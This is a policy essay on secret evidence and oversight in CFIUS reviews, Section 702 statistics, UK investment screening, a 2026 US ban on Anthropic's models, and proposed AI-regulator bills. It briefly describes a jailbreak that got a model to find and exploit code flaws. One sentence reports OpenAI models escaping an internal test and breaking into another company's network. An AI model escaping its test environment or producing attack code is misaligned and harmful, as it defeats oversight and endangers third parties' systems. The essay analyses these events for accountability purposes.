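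Most deals survive. Companies abandoned seven deals over security and two reached the President, which together make up about one in twenty of the deals that went through a full notice. Over ten years, Presidents decided nine cases out of 2,263 notices, so a buyer is much more likely to give up than to receive a presidential order.

### Where the numbers run out

Seven deals were abandoned either because no conditions would remove the danger or because the companies refused CFIUS's terms, but CFIUS doesn't say how many failed for each reason. The first reason might point to a serious threat, and the second to excessive demands. The three "commercial" failures are no clearer, because a buyer whose financing expired during a long investigation could call that a commercial reason.

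The figure for conditions can also mislead, because only 15 of the 25 notices ended in a cleared deal with a security agreement. Most of the others involved deals that the companies were abandoning, or temporary measures while the committee finished its work. CFIUS lists the kinds of conditions it used, such as separate computer networks and government-approved directors, but doesn't say whether they worked. There were 234 agreements and conditions but only 40 site visits, so officials visited at most about one in six.

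CFIUS acknowledges that many violations don't lead to a penalty, but doesn't give the number of violations. It does report two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing. The statute requires the full report to Congress to describe any action to impose penalties, so Congress may know more. CFIUS can disclose more when it chooses, as it did in 2024 when it named T-Mobile in announcing a $60 million penalty against the company.

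Readers can sometimes identify a deal that an annual report doesn't name. CFIUS mentions one agreement that followed a new review of a deal filed in 2024 and prohibited in 2025. The deal is clearly Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, but CFIUS doesn't explain the reversal. It also appears to count President Biden's January 2025 order prohibiting the purchase under 2024, the year the companies filed.

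Officials can also meet a reporting requirement without providing the analysis it calls for. Since 2007 the Treasury has had to analyse how investment from certain countries, including those that boycott Israel, affects national security. For 2025 it found 13 such deals, with a known value of $58.5 billion. The section on national security effects describes the committee's usual procedure for reviewing deals rather than the effects of these deals.

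Secrecy better justifies another gap. Congress wants to know each year whether any country or company has a coordinated strategy to buy American firms with critical technologies. CFIUS replies that it can't publish a "meaningful summary" of the intelligence agencies' conclusions. It then provides a table of filings by the buyer's home country, with Japan first at 20 and China at eight. The table is accurate but could easily mislead, because a government secretly trying to buy technology would be unlikely to voluntarily submit its purchases for review.

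### The searches nobody counted

American surveillance agencies publish much more careful statistics than CFIUS does, but they still got an important number wrong. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began releasing these statistics in 2014, the year after Snowden's leaks. Many concern Section 702, a law that lets the government collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and the FBI can search it for a particular American's name or email address.

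In its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), ODNI explains how it counts these searches. Six searches for the same email address count as one. If agents run fifty search terms as a batch and one belongs to an American, all fifty count. ODNI also explains sudden changes. The number of Americans whose identities the NSA revealed to other agencies on request rose from 12,873 to 24,487 in 2025 because of a single report on foreign cyberattacks. Without that explanation, a reader might have suspected a new programme of spying on Americans.

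The FBI's published total of Section 702 searches fell from 57,094 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet, reports a 94 percent fall since 2022. These totals were incomplete because they left out searches made with a filter in an FBI system. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* describes how the filter let agents choose from a list of people who had been in contact with a foreign target and read their messages. The FBI didn't regard this as a search, so it didn't count it, and agents probably didn't record their reasons or get a lawyer's approval, both of which a 2024 law required.

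Justice Department lawyers noticed the filter in August 2024, and the FBI disabled it in early 2025. The surveillance court described the problem in an opinion of March 18, 2025, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants agents to get warrants for such searches. ODNI published the figure of 5,518 that April without mentioning the filter. The opinion wasn't public until September. In its next report, in April 2026, ODNI gave the same figure for 2024 and again didn't mention the filter in the section on FBI searches.

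Nobody knows how many searches are missing. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress in January that the number of violations is unknown for the same reason. The privacy board, which kept issuing reports after losing most of its members, was more favourable. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, the board found that the FBI had followed the newest rules 98.5 percent of the time, but worried that agents might now be avoiding proper searches. The blog describes the filter as a menu for narrowing a search. Searches probably did fall a great deal, because the rules became stricter and agents feared breaking them, but the reported fall of 94 percent is too exact because the total leaves out a whole way of searching.

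ODNI's fixed, published definition of a search didn't prevent the mistake, because the FBI decided which activities the definition covered. The mistake became known because Justice Department lawyers examined what agents were doing and a court described the problem in writing.

### When the secret comes out too late

Since 2024, officials who begin a declassification review of an important surveillance court opinion have had 180 days to finish it. They seem to use nearly all of that time. ODNI released the March 2025 opinion after 178 days and one from February 20 after 180. In the February opinion, the court refused permission to use Section 702 against drug trafficking because the CIA's and NSA's rules didn't protect Americans well enough. The agencies changed the rules, and the court approved them in April. The annual statistics include the refusal, and readers can now find the reason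 for it in the released opinion.

A six-month wait can make a ruling useless to a legislator who has to vote next week. In May 2026, with Section 702 due for renewal, a newer ruling on filters was still secret. The American Prospect (2026), citing talking points that the administration had sent to Congress, reported that the court had told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools". Members could read the government's summary, but the public couldn't check it against the ruling. On June 9, three days before the law was due to expire, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that officials were still resisting Senator Wyden's attempts to get an opinion released. Cato had asked for the FBI's own records of violations, and the bureau planned to hand over the first 128 pages in August.

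### Britain names the companies

British ministers must also report each year on their investment-screening law, and outsiders can check the most important total, the number of final orders. Ministers issue a final order when they block a deal or impose conditions on it, and they must publish a notice of each order, according to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The notices name the companies and briefly describe the risk and the remedy. LetterOne's forced sale of its broadband company became public through such a notice, whereas CFIUS keeps its agreements confidential. Ministers needn't publish anything about a deal before a final order, so deals that companies abandon during a review can remain secret in Britain too.

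The newest report covers the year to March 2026. The government received 1,324 notifications, 1,135 of them mandatory, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). The government examined 54 of the notified deals more closely, as well as six that nobody had notified (Bristows). It issued nine final orders, one of which blocked a purchase.

These orders amount to less than 1 percent of the notified deals that British officials reviewed, while CFIUS attached a security agreement to 7 percent of its notices when it cleared them. Most British filings are compulsory and include many harmless deals, whereas most American buyers can choose whether to file, so the lower British rate doesn't show that Britain is more lenient.

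The number of final orders fell to nine, from 17 the year before. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) suggests that the government may be becoming more selective. But the government closely examined almost the same share of deals in both years, so the fall might equally mean that buyers proposed less risky deals or gave up before an order was made. The notices show what happened in each of the nine cases, but not why there were fewer of them.

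The British government has also published more than the Act requires. In its report for 2023-24, it added the number of withdrawals by area of the economy and the average time taken to issue a final order. It also corrected earlier figures in a spreadsheet (UK government), which suggests that someone is checking them.

### Late, and perhaps unread

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how many of the reports Congress requires arrive on time, but the known cases aren't encouraging. Since 1986 the law has required the President to send Congress a national security strategy every year. George W. Bush and Barack Obama each sent two in eight years. CFIUS published its figures for 2016 and 2017 together in late 2019, though the July deadline for its report to Congress doesn't apply to the public version. It has published much sooner since then.

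Congress asks for so many reports that it can't read them all closely. The Washington Post found in 2014 that Congress was expecting 4,291 that year. Classified reports are harder to read because members normally have to go to a secure room to see them. Before the Senate voted to authorise war in Iraq in 2002, the intelligence agencies gave members a secret assessment of Iraq's weapons that ran to more than 90 pages. The Post later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. The full text contained dissents that might have made some senators hesitate.

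Members of Congress pay more attention to a programme's figures when they have to vote on the programme. Both sides of the Section 702 debate argued about the FBI's totals because the programme would end unless Congress renewed it. CFIUS's powers have no expiry date, so members don't have to study its report for a renewal vote.

### What a better report would contain

Congress took a more demanding approach in December 2025, when it passed a law on American investment in sensitive foreign technology. According to PolicyRisk's *§4583 Report*, the Treasury's annual report must identify the foreign party and the technology in each enforcement action. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The Treasury and Commerce Secretaries must also testify about the programme every year for five years. Their testimony is probably more useful than another table, because a named official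 has to answer when a legislator asks why a number changed. The first report isn't due until mid-2027, so it is too early to tell whether officials will put all the important information in the annex.

CFIUS could improve its annual report without revealing secrets. It could state how many due process letters it sent, how many companies replied, and how often a reply led it to drop a concern or soften a condition. If no reply changed anything in several hundred cases, the right that Ralls won would seem to have little practical value. CFIUS could also report separately the deals for which it found no adequate conditions and those in which the companies refused its terms, and it could count violations as well as penalties. These totals would need fixed definitions, so that officials could not improve their record by changing what they count, and CFIUS would need to publish a correction whenever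 a total was wrong.

Even good totals wouldn't show whether a particular decision was right. To judge that, readers would need to see the reasons, published once they were no longer dangerous to reveal. Historically valuable classified records generally become public after 25 years, with exceptions for matters such as intelligence sources. Under that rule, the secret reasons for blocking Ralls's wind farms in 2012 could stay classified until the end of 2037. The confidentiality of companies' filings with CFIUS has no end date.

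## Who checks the officials who can now block an AI model?

CFIUS keeps its evidence secret, but anyone can read the statute and regulations it works under. Since June 2026, American officials have been deciding when companies may release their most powerful AI models, and they refuse to publish the main document that sets out how they decide. They have used a voluntary review that President Trump ordered on June 2 and export control law, which the Commerce Department used ten days later to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

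### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), puts three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. They must consult the White House's cyber and science offices and the Commerce Department's standards institute.

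The President gave these agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The agencies had the same 60 days to design a framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access to it. That access can last up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", which officials help choose and which get the model early. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the President had dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day review after AI companies objected.

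Together, these agencies work much like a hybrid body, but they have no chair and Congress has passed no statute for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model and relies on money the agencies already have. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 60 days instead of 30, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order.

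One clause of the order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. R Street argues that the June ban on Anthropic's models was exactly the kind of licensing the order disclaimed. The ban and the clause are hard to reconcile as policy, but they can coexist legally because the clause limits only that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws.

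### What officials won't publish

The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4 and said they would not release it publicly (Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026)). Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. It covers only closed models, which others can't download, and it doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model under it (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reported that companies had seen a draft and sent back changes but were now working largely from memory. Developers who weren't at the meetings know even less, and some in the industry told Semafor that these firms may not volunteer for review as a result.

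Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7. It sued on September 1 and explained why in Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government soon handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost uninformative. The two sides then agreed on a shorter list of documents. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement.

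Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's October 30 letter of refusal, which came with an index of the 30 withheld records. The government says that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It also relies on exemptions for cybersecurity information and internal deliberation. The only record it identified on the framework's legal authority was a May draft of an executive order on AI security, which it also withheld.

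The other 28 records reveal more, even as a list. They are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a model. The first is dated June 25, so officials were approving companies' customers at least five weeks before they finished the framework.

Some of this secrecy makes sense. A developer who knew the NSA's exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists. But neither is an obvious reason to keep secret who decides, how long they may take and how a developer can object.

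The public may also be getting less information about the tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, used to publish some of its evaluations of AI models. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports while they carried out the President's order.

### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations doing defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

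The letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg, which obtained a copy, reported in *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it to.

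Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

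Neither ground clearly applies. The regulation is about particular countries, but the letter also shut out Canadians. It's also doubtful that using a model remotely is an export, because the model stays on a server, usually in the United States, and only the answer goes abroad. The department's export control bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software isn't an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

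The government's best reply is that a user who can distill a model, by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers, has arguably received the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the code. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests another theory, that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. That could justify controls on dangerous answers, but the letter controlled the whole model.

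### Several reasons for one ban

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). Current and former officials have since offered several explanations. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make the model work as a cyberweapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. An unnamed official told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

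These explanations could all be true, but each calls for a different response, and Anthropic, like Ralls, didn't know which concern to answer. It could repair a safeguard in two weeks but could do little about the government's own networks.

Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. The technique amounted to asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found the technique and written a report on it. When Anthropic tested the report's examples, less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

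Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, but anyone with the Amazon report could repeat its tests on the other models. R Street quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought Amazon's team was asking the same questions ordinary defenders ask. If that is right, much of the evidence behind the ban was a private company's research into a commercial product. It may not have been classified, in which case officials could have sent it to Anthropic with the letter.

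### How the ban ended

Officials and Anthropic talked every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding of "significant progress", but the letter didn't explain which protocols and standards Anthropic had agreed to work on. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were available again on July 1.

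Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The company admits that the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong.

Lutnick's final letter also set terms, listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic must look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its promises or circumstances change. These terms resemble the conditions CFIUS puts on a purchase, but Congress has told CFIUS when it may impose conditions and has set no such rules for AI models. The promise about future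 models also goes well beyond the flaw that Amazon reported.

### What is left for a court

Congress has barred most court challenges to export controls under the Administrative Procedure Act. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts decisions under the 2018 Act from the requirements for public comment and formal hearings, and from the whole chapter on judicial review. An exception for certain penalties still allows a company facing a civil fine to demand a hearing. The Freedom of Information Act also continues to apply.

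A company could get that hearing by defying the letter and defending itself later, as Suirui did with the President's order. Few companies would risk this, because wilful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

The exemption doesn't expressly forbid every lawsuit, so under the presumption the D.C. Circuit applied in *Ralls*, courts can probably still hear constitutional claims. They can also hear claims that officials acted ultra vires, meaning beyond any power the law gives them.

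Ultra vires claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that the 2018 Act didn't let the Commerce Department blacklist it over forced labour. The D.C. Circuit required proof that the department had broken a specific and clear prohibition, and refused to suspend the listing. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

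This standard weakens the argument about remote access. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge would decide what "export" means and might well reject the department's reading, but in an ultra vires case the department can win with a poor reading as long as it isn't plainly forbidden.

A better argument may be that the department skipped a step. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members cite a requirement for interagency review and public notice before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Kessler later testified that no interagency review took place and that none was required. The department could answer that interim controls are meant for cases that can't wait, or that the military intelligence rule was enough by itself.

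Anthropic could cite *Ralls* and *Hesai* to argue that due process required officials to show it the unclassified evidence before acting. The government would plead urgency, as it did successfully in Washington over the Pentagon's designation. A dangerous flaw in a three-day-old model is a plausible emergency, but an emergency only justifies delaying the hearing. Bloomberg reports that the letter explained how to apply for a licence, but an applicant can't do much to address an objection it doesn't know.

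Anthropic could also claim retaliation, given its quarrel with the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. But Hegseth didn't sign the letter, and Anthropic would have to show that his grievance influenced the Commerce Department's decision.

Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23. TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued* explains that Legion had lost Fable because some of its developers work from Canada. Legion argues that no existing export classification covers a model people use over the internet. The government can say that the case became moot when the controls ended. Legion can reply that Lutnick has reserved the power to bring them back, and that an 18-day ban is too short for a court to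 review. The same argument revived Ralls's claims against CFIUS. In March, Judge Lin took a little over two weeks to suspend the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, which was fast for a federal court.

### What Congress and the inspector general learned

Congress had no special right to advance warning. The President must tell two committees before changing the export regulations, but a letter to one company doesn't change them. The four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on June 18. They asked twelve questions about his evidence, his legal authority and what Anthropic would have to do to get the ban lifted. They also suggested a classified meeting if he needed one. That day, Duncan (2026) reported in The Washington Post that the government had still given no official explanation.

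Kessler gave the fullest public answers in July before the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in an exchange reported by S&P Global (2026). He wouldn't say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, but insisted that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, assesses models. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of Fable's original safeguards. Nobody has publicly explained whether its experts held that view on June 12 and, if they did, whether someone above them disagreed or didn't ask them.

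Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. The official they were questioning needed Congress to approve an increase in the bureau's enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

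On August 3, five Democratic senators sent the administration nine more requests in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They asked how a company could rebut the evidence and appeal, and requested an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. If he had received a closed briefing on the ban, it evidently hadn't settled these questions.

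The Commerce Department's inspector general could probably find out more than anyone else outside the department's leadership, because the Secretary has no power to stop an audit on security grounds. There is no public sign of such an audit. In February, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the acting inspector general to investigate a different export decision, the sale of AI chips to the United Arab Emirates. An audit of the voluntary review would be harder because the Treasury Secretary can stop his own inspector general, the NSA sets the threshold, and the National Cyber Director's office, which handles the framework's records, has no inspector general.

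The five tests for a check give a poor result for almost everyone who looked at the June ban:

| Who looked at it? | In time? | Saw the evidence? | Independent? | Could change the outcome? | Can the public tell? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, testing the safeguards | Yes | Apparently | No, it belongs to the department | By advising Lutnick | Only from Anthropic's account |
| Congress | It asked in time, but got its main public answers after the ban | Not in public | Yes | Only by pressure or a new law | Yes, from letters and a hearing |
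| The court in Legion's case | Legion sued on the eleventh day of the ban | It could ask for it | Yes | Yes, on narrow grounds | Yes |
| Commerce's inspector general | No | Could demand it | Partly | No | No known review |

The ban ended quickly, and CAISI's testing probably helped. But an outsider can't tell whether Lutnick lifted it because Anthropic had removed a danger, because officials had overestimated the danger, or because the company had promised enough. The new filter fixed a serious weakness if Sacks is right, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it blocks something that much weaker models will do anyway.

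### Licensing in all but name?

Critics on the left and right say the government now licenses AI models without any of the rules a licensing law would contain. When the order came out, an essay in Just Security argued that a compulsory permit system would need a statute and that courts would quickly block one created without it. Officials have avoided that problem by inviting companies to a voluntary review instead of creating a formal permit, and the companies remember what happened to Anthropic. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal".

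OpenAI's behaviour supports the critics. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a general release, according to the Center for American Progress. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the order as an involuntary preapproval system. The Cato Institute (2026) thinks that unpublished testing rules violate the rule of law.

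The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democrats. Nothing suggests that officials have done this, but the partner lists are among the records the government is withholding, so outsiders cannot rule it out.

A second group accepts that the government needs the power to stop a dangerous model but thinks export control law is the wrong source for it. Anthropic wrote on the day of the ban that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in a statute. Transformer agrees that companies shouldn't decide alone what risks society will bear, but objects that the ban followed no agreed threshold and came after customers had started relying on the model. Rozenshtein, who finds the legal authority for the ban at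 least plausible, also wants Congress to write the standards. Even the Center for American Progress would let a President restrict a model temporarily if courts could review the decision and perhaps Congress could override it.

The officials say they had to act quickly. If a jailbreak does turn a public model into a weapon, anyone who learns of it can use it the same day, and a rule that takes months to write would come too late. Sacks presents the letter as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. Officials can also point to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. Even the five senators who criticised the administration's methods cited that incident as proof that the government can't be passive.

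That is a good argument for letting someone halt a release on a Friday evening, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to guess at the reason or why the framework was still secret in November. The senators add that unpredictable bans also harm security, because customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones.

The department could also act fairly fast in public. Mayer Brown notes that export law has a holding category for items that officials haven't yet classified. The bureau could use it to publish a control that describes the worrying capabilities and applies to every developer whose models have them. Such a control lapses after a year unless officials extend it or move the item to a permanent category.

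## What checks would a standing AI regulator need?

Some members of Congress want to replace private letters and an unpublished framework with a regulator that takes its powers from a statute. By early December 2026, there were three bills to create one inside the Commerce Department. Under any of them, the regulator would sometimes act on intelligence that the developer can't read.

### Three bills

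*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. In the table, "not discussed" means that the paper's comparison doesn't cover a point, though the bill itself may well do so.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
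|---|---|---|---|
| When can the government stop a model? | When it is dangerous, though the bill sets no binding safety standards | Until the regulator approves its release | When the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous; it must also meet government standards |
| Who tests models? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
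| Notice, written reasons, appeal | Not discussed | Not discussed | The sponsors promise "due process" |
| Classified evidence | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Inspector general, reports and briefings to Congress | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Expiry of an order | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |

Rep. Sara Jacobs' office promised due process in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), which also describes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". It was published before the draft and doesn't explain what the process would be.

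The MONITOR Act's licensing system needs a deadline more than the other two do. If a developer can't release a model without approval, the regulator can block the release by doing nothing, and the developer has no order to challenge. Courts can order an agency to make an overdue decision, but they tend to tolerate delay. The Constitution may not help much either, because an applicant for a new licence often has no protected property interest under due process unless the statute limits the regulator's discretion. Congress would have to give applicants a statutory right to reasons and a prompt answer.

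Hashim and colleagues report that under the SAFE draft, the Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of the bill would wait 18 months. They object that this wait is too long for safety. It could also be bad for accountability, because if the procedural protections are among the delayed parts, the Secretary could halt models for a year and a half without them. The protections could easily start on the same day as the halting power, since requirements such as giving written reasons don't depend on building a laboratory first.

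The same draft would let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, set limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Such a limit could stay in force for years. A right of review that applies only when the government blocks a release wouldn't cover it.

### Clues from other drafts

Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who is not formally on the revised bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model by emergency order, even inside the company that built it. According to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, that version would also have exempted assessment reports and their supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Companies have good reasons to want the exemption, but a FOIA lawsuit revealed that officials were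 approving AI companies' customers.

The July bill also gave whistleblowers no way to report violations, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, criticises in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In September ARI (2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards and for independent audits of AI companies. Most of the public argument has been about such checks on companies, but a regulator that uses secret evidence also needs checks on its own conduct.

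Another bill would create a hybrid body more openly than any of the three main bills. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes emergency orders that the Department of Homeland Security would issue in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

### An invented case

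The following company, models and events are invented. Fenwick sells an AI model called Heron 2 and plans to release Heron 3 on March 1. It has quietly let a few partners try Heron 3 since February 9.

An intelligence agency has intercepted a chat in which a member of a ransomware gang boasts that "the new Heron" wrote him code for breaking into water companies' control systems, and pastes in part of the instructions he used. He means Heron 2, because the chat took place on February 2, a week before a preview first gave outsiders access to Heron 3. The agency's analyst, who knows the date of the chat but not of the preview, assumes he means Heron 3. Fenwick knows when the preview began but doesn't know the chat exists.

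On March 1 the new AI regulator blocks Heron 3. In the first scenario, Congress has copied the CFIUS rules, with the Commerce Secretary in the President's place. The regulator and the Secretary have 105 days in all. Fenwick gets a due process letter, and a finality clause protects the Secretary's findings from judicial review.

| Who? | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 105 | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
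| Fenwick | The release is blocked | The regulator fears attacks on infrastructure, and cites Heron 3's published test scores | The block is final | Nothing new |
| Judge | Nothing | Nothing | Can read the chat alone, but can't review the finding of danger | Nothing new |
| Committees | Nothing they can insist on | Nothing they can insist on | Can ask for a briefing; the intelligence committees get the threat analysis | The secret version names Fenwick |
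| Inspector general | Can ask for the regulator's file | Has the gist of the chat, if he asked | May still lack the original | Depends on whether he opened an audit |
| Public | Heron 3 is late | Heron 3 is late | The Secretary has blocked Heron 3 | The number of blocks has gone up by one |

Fenwick answers the letter with a long account of its safeguards that doesn't address the mistake. The checks would catch the mistake only if Fenwick's lawyers happened to mention the preview date in their court papers and an alert judge compared it with the date on the chat. The mistake harms the public more than it harms Fenwick, because Heron 2 is still on sale and the gang is still using it.

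Now suppose Congress has added some checks. The first order lasts only 14 days unless the Secretary renews it with written reasons. Fenwick gets a summary of the classified evidence, and a special advocate may read the rest. A tester with a clearance may repeat any experiment on the model. A judge must rule within 30 days. One auditor can trace the evidence through any agency, and the commerce and intelligence committees get notice at once.

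| Who? | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 9 | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | A criminal group reportedly got Heron 3 to write attack code in early February | The same | The block is over, and Heron 2 needs an urgent repair | Its case ended because of a factual error |
| Judge | The summary and the order | The chat, and the advocate's argument about its date | The test results | Nothing new |
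| Committees | The order and its reasons | The secret evidence, in a closed briefing | The regulator's mistake | How often such mistakes happen |
| Auditor | The order | Can read the original chat | Starts tracing the mistake | Who misread the chat, and how |
| Public | A 14-day block over a cyber risk | The same | The block is over | One block ended because of a factual error |

The summary is nearly enough to solve the problem, because it lets Fenwick reply that no outsider had Heron 3 before February 9. But "early February" could mean February 10, and a more exact date might reveal the interception. The advocate spends two days with Fenwick's engineers before opening the file, so she notices the problem as soon as she sees the chat. The tester then tries the gang's instructions 100 times on each model. Heron 2 writes the code 30 times, and Heron 3 never does. The regulator withdraws the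 order but waits until Fenwick has repaired Heron 2 before publicly explaining why, to avoid warning the gang.

This example somewhat favors the added tools, because one date exposes the error. If the chat had taken place on February 20 and the gang had really used Heron 3, both designs would have correctly kept the model off the market. Under the second, Fenwick would also have known what to repair. A harder case is an informer who reports that the gang plans to buy access to Heron 3 and attack in April. No test of the model can check that report, and the advocate's client has probably never heard of the gang, so the judge must again decide how far to trust the officials.

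### Testing the model again

Someone with access to an AI model can often repeat the experiment that alarmed the government, whereas nobody can rerun Suirui's purchase of Jupiter to see whether Chinese intelligence would have used it. Anthropic repeated such an experiment in June when it tried the examples from Amazon's report on other models. But Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent tester with a security clearance would be better. The idea that such a tester could check the regulator as well as the developer is an inference from that episode.

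The tester needs the exact version of the model that worried the government, with the same filters, because even an update that looks harmless can change the result. She should also test older and rival models, since blocking one model achieves little if the others write the same code.

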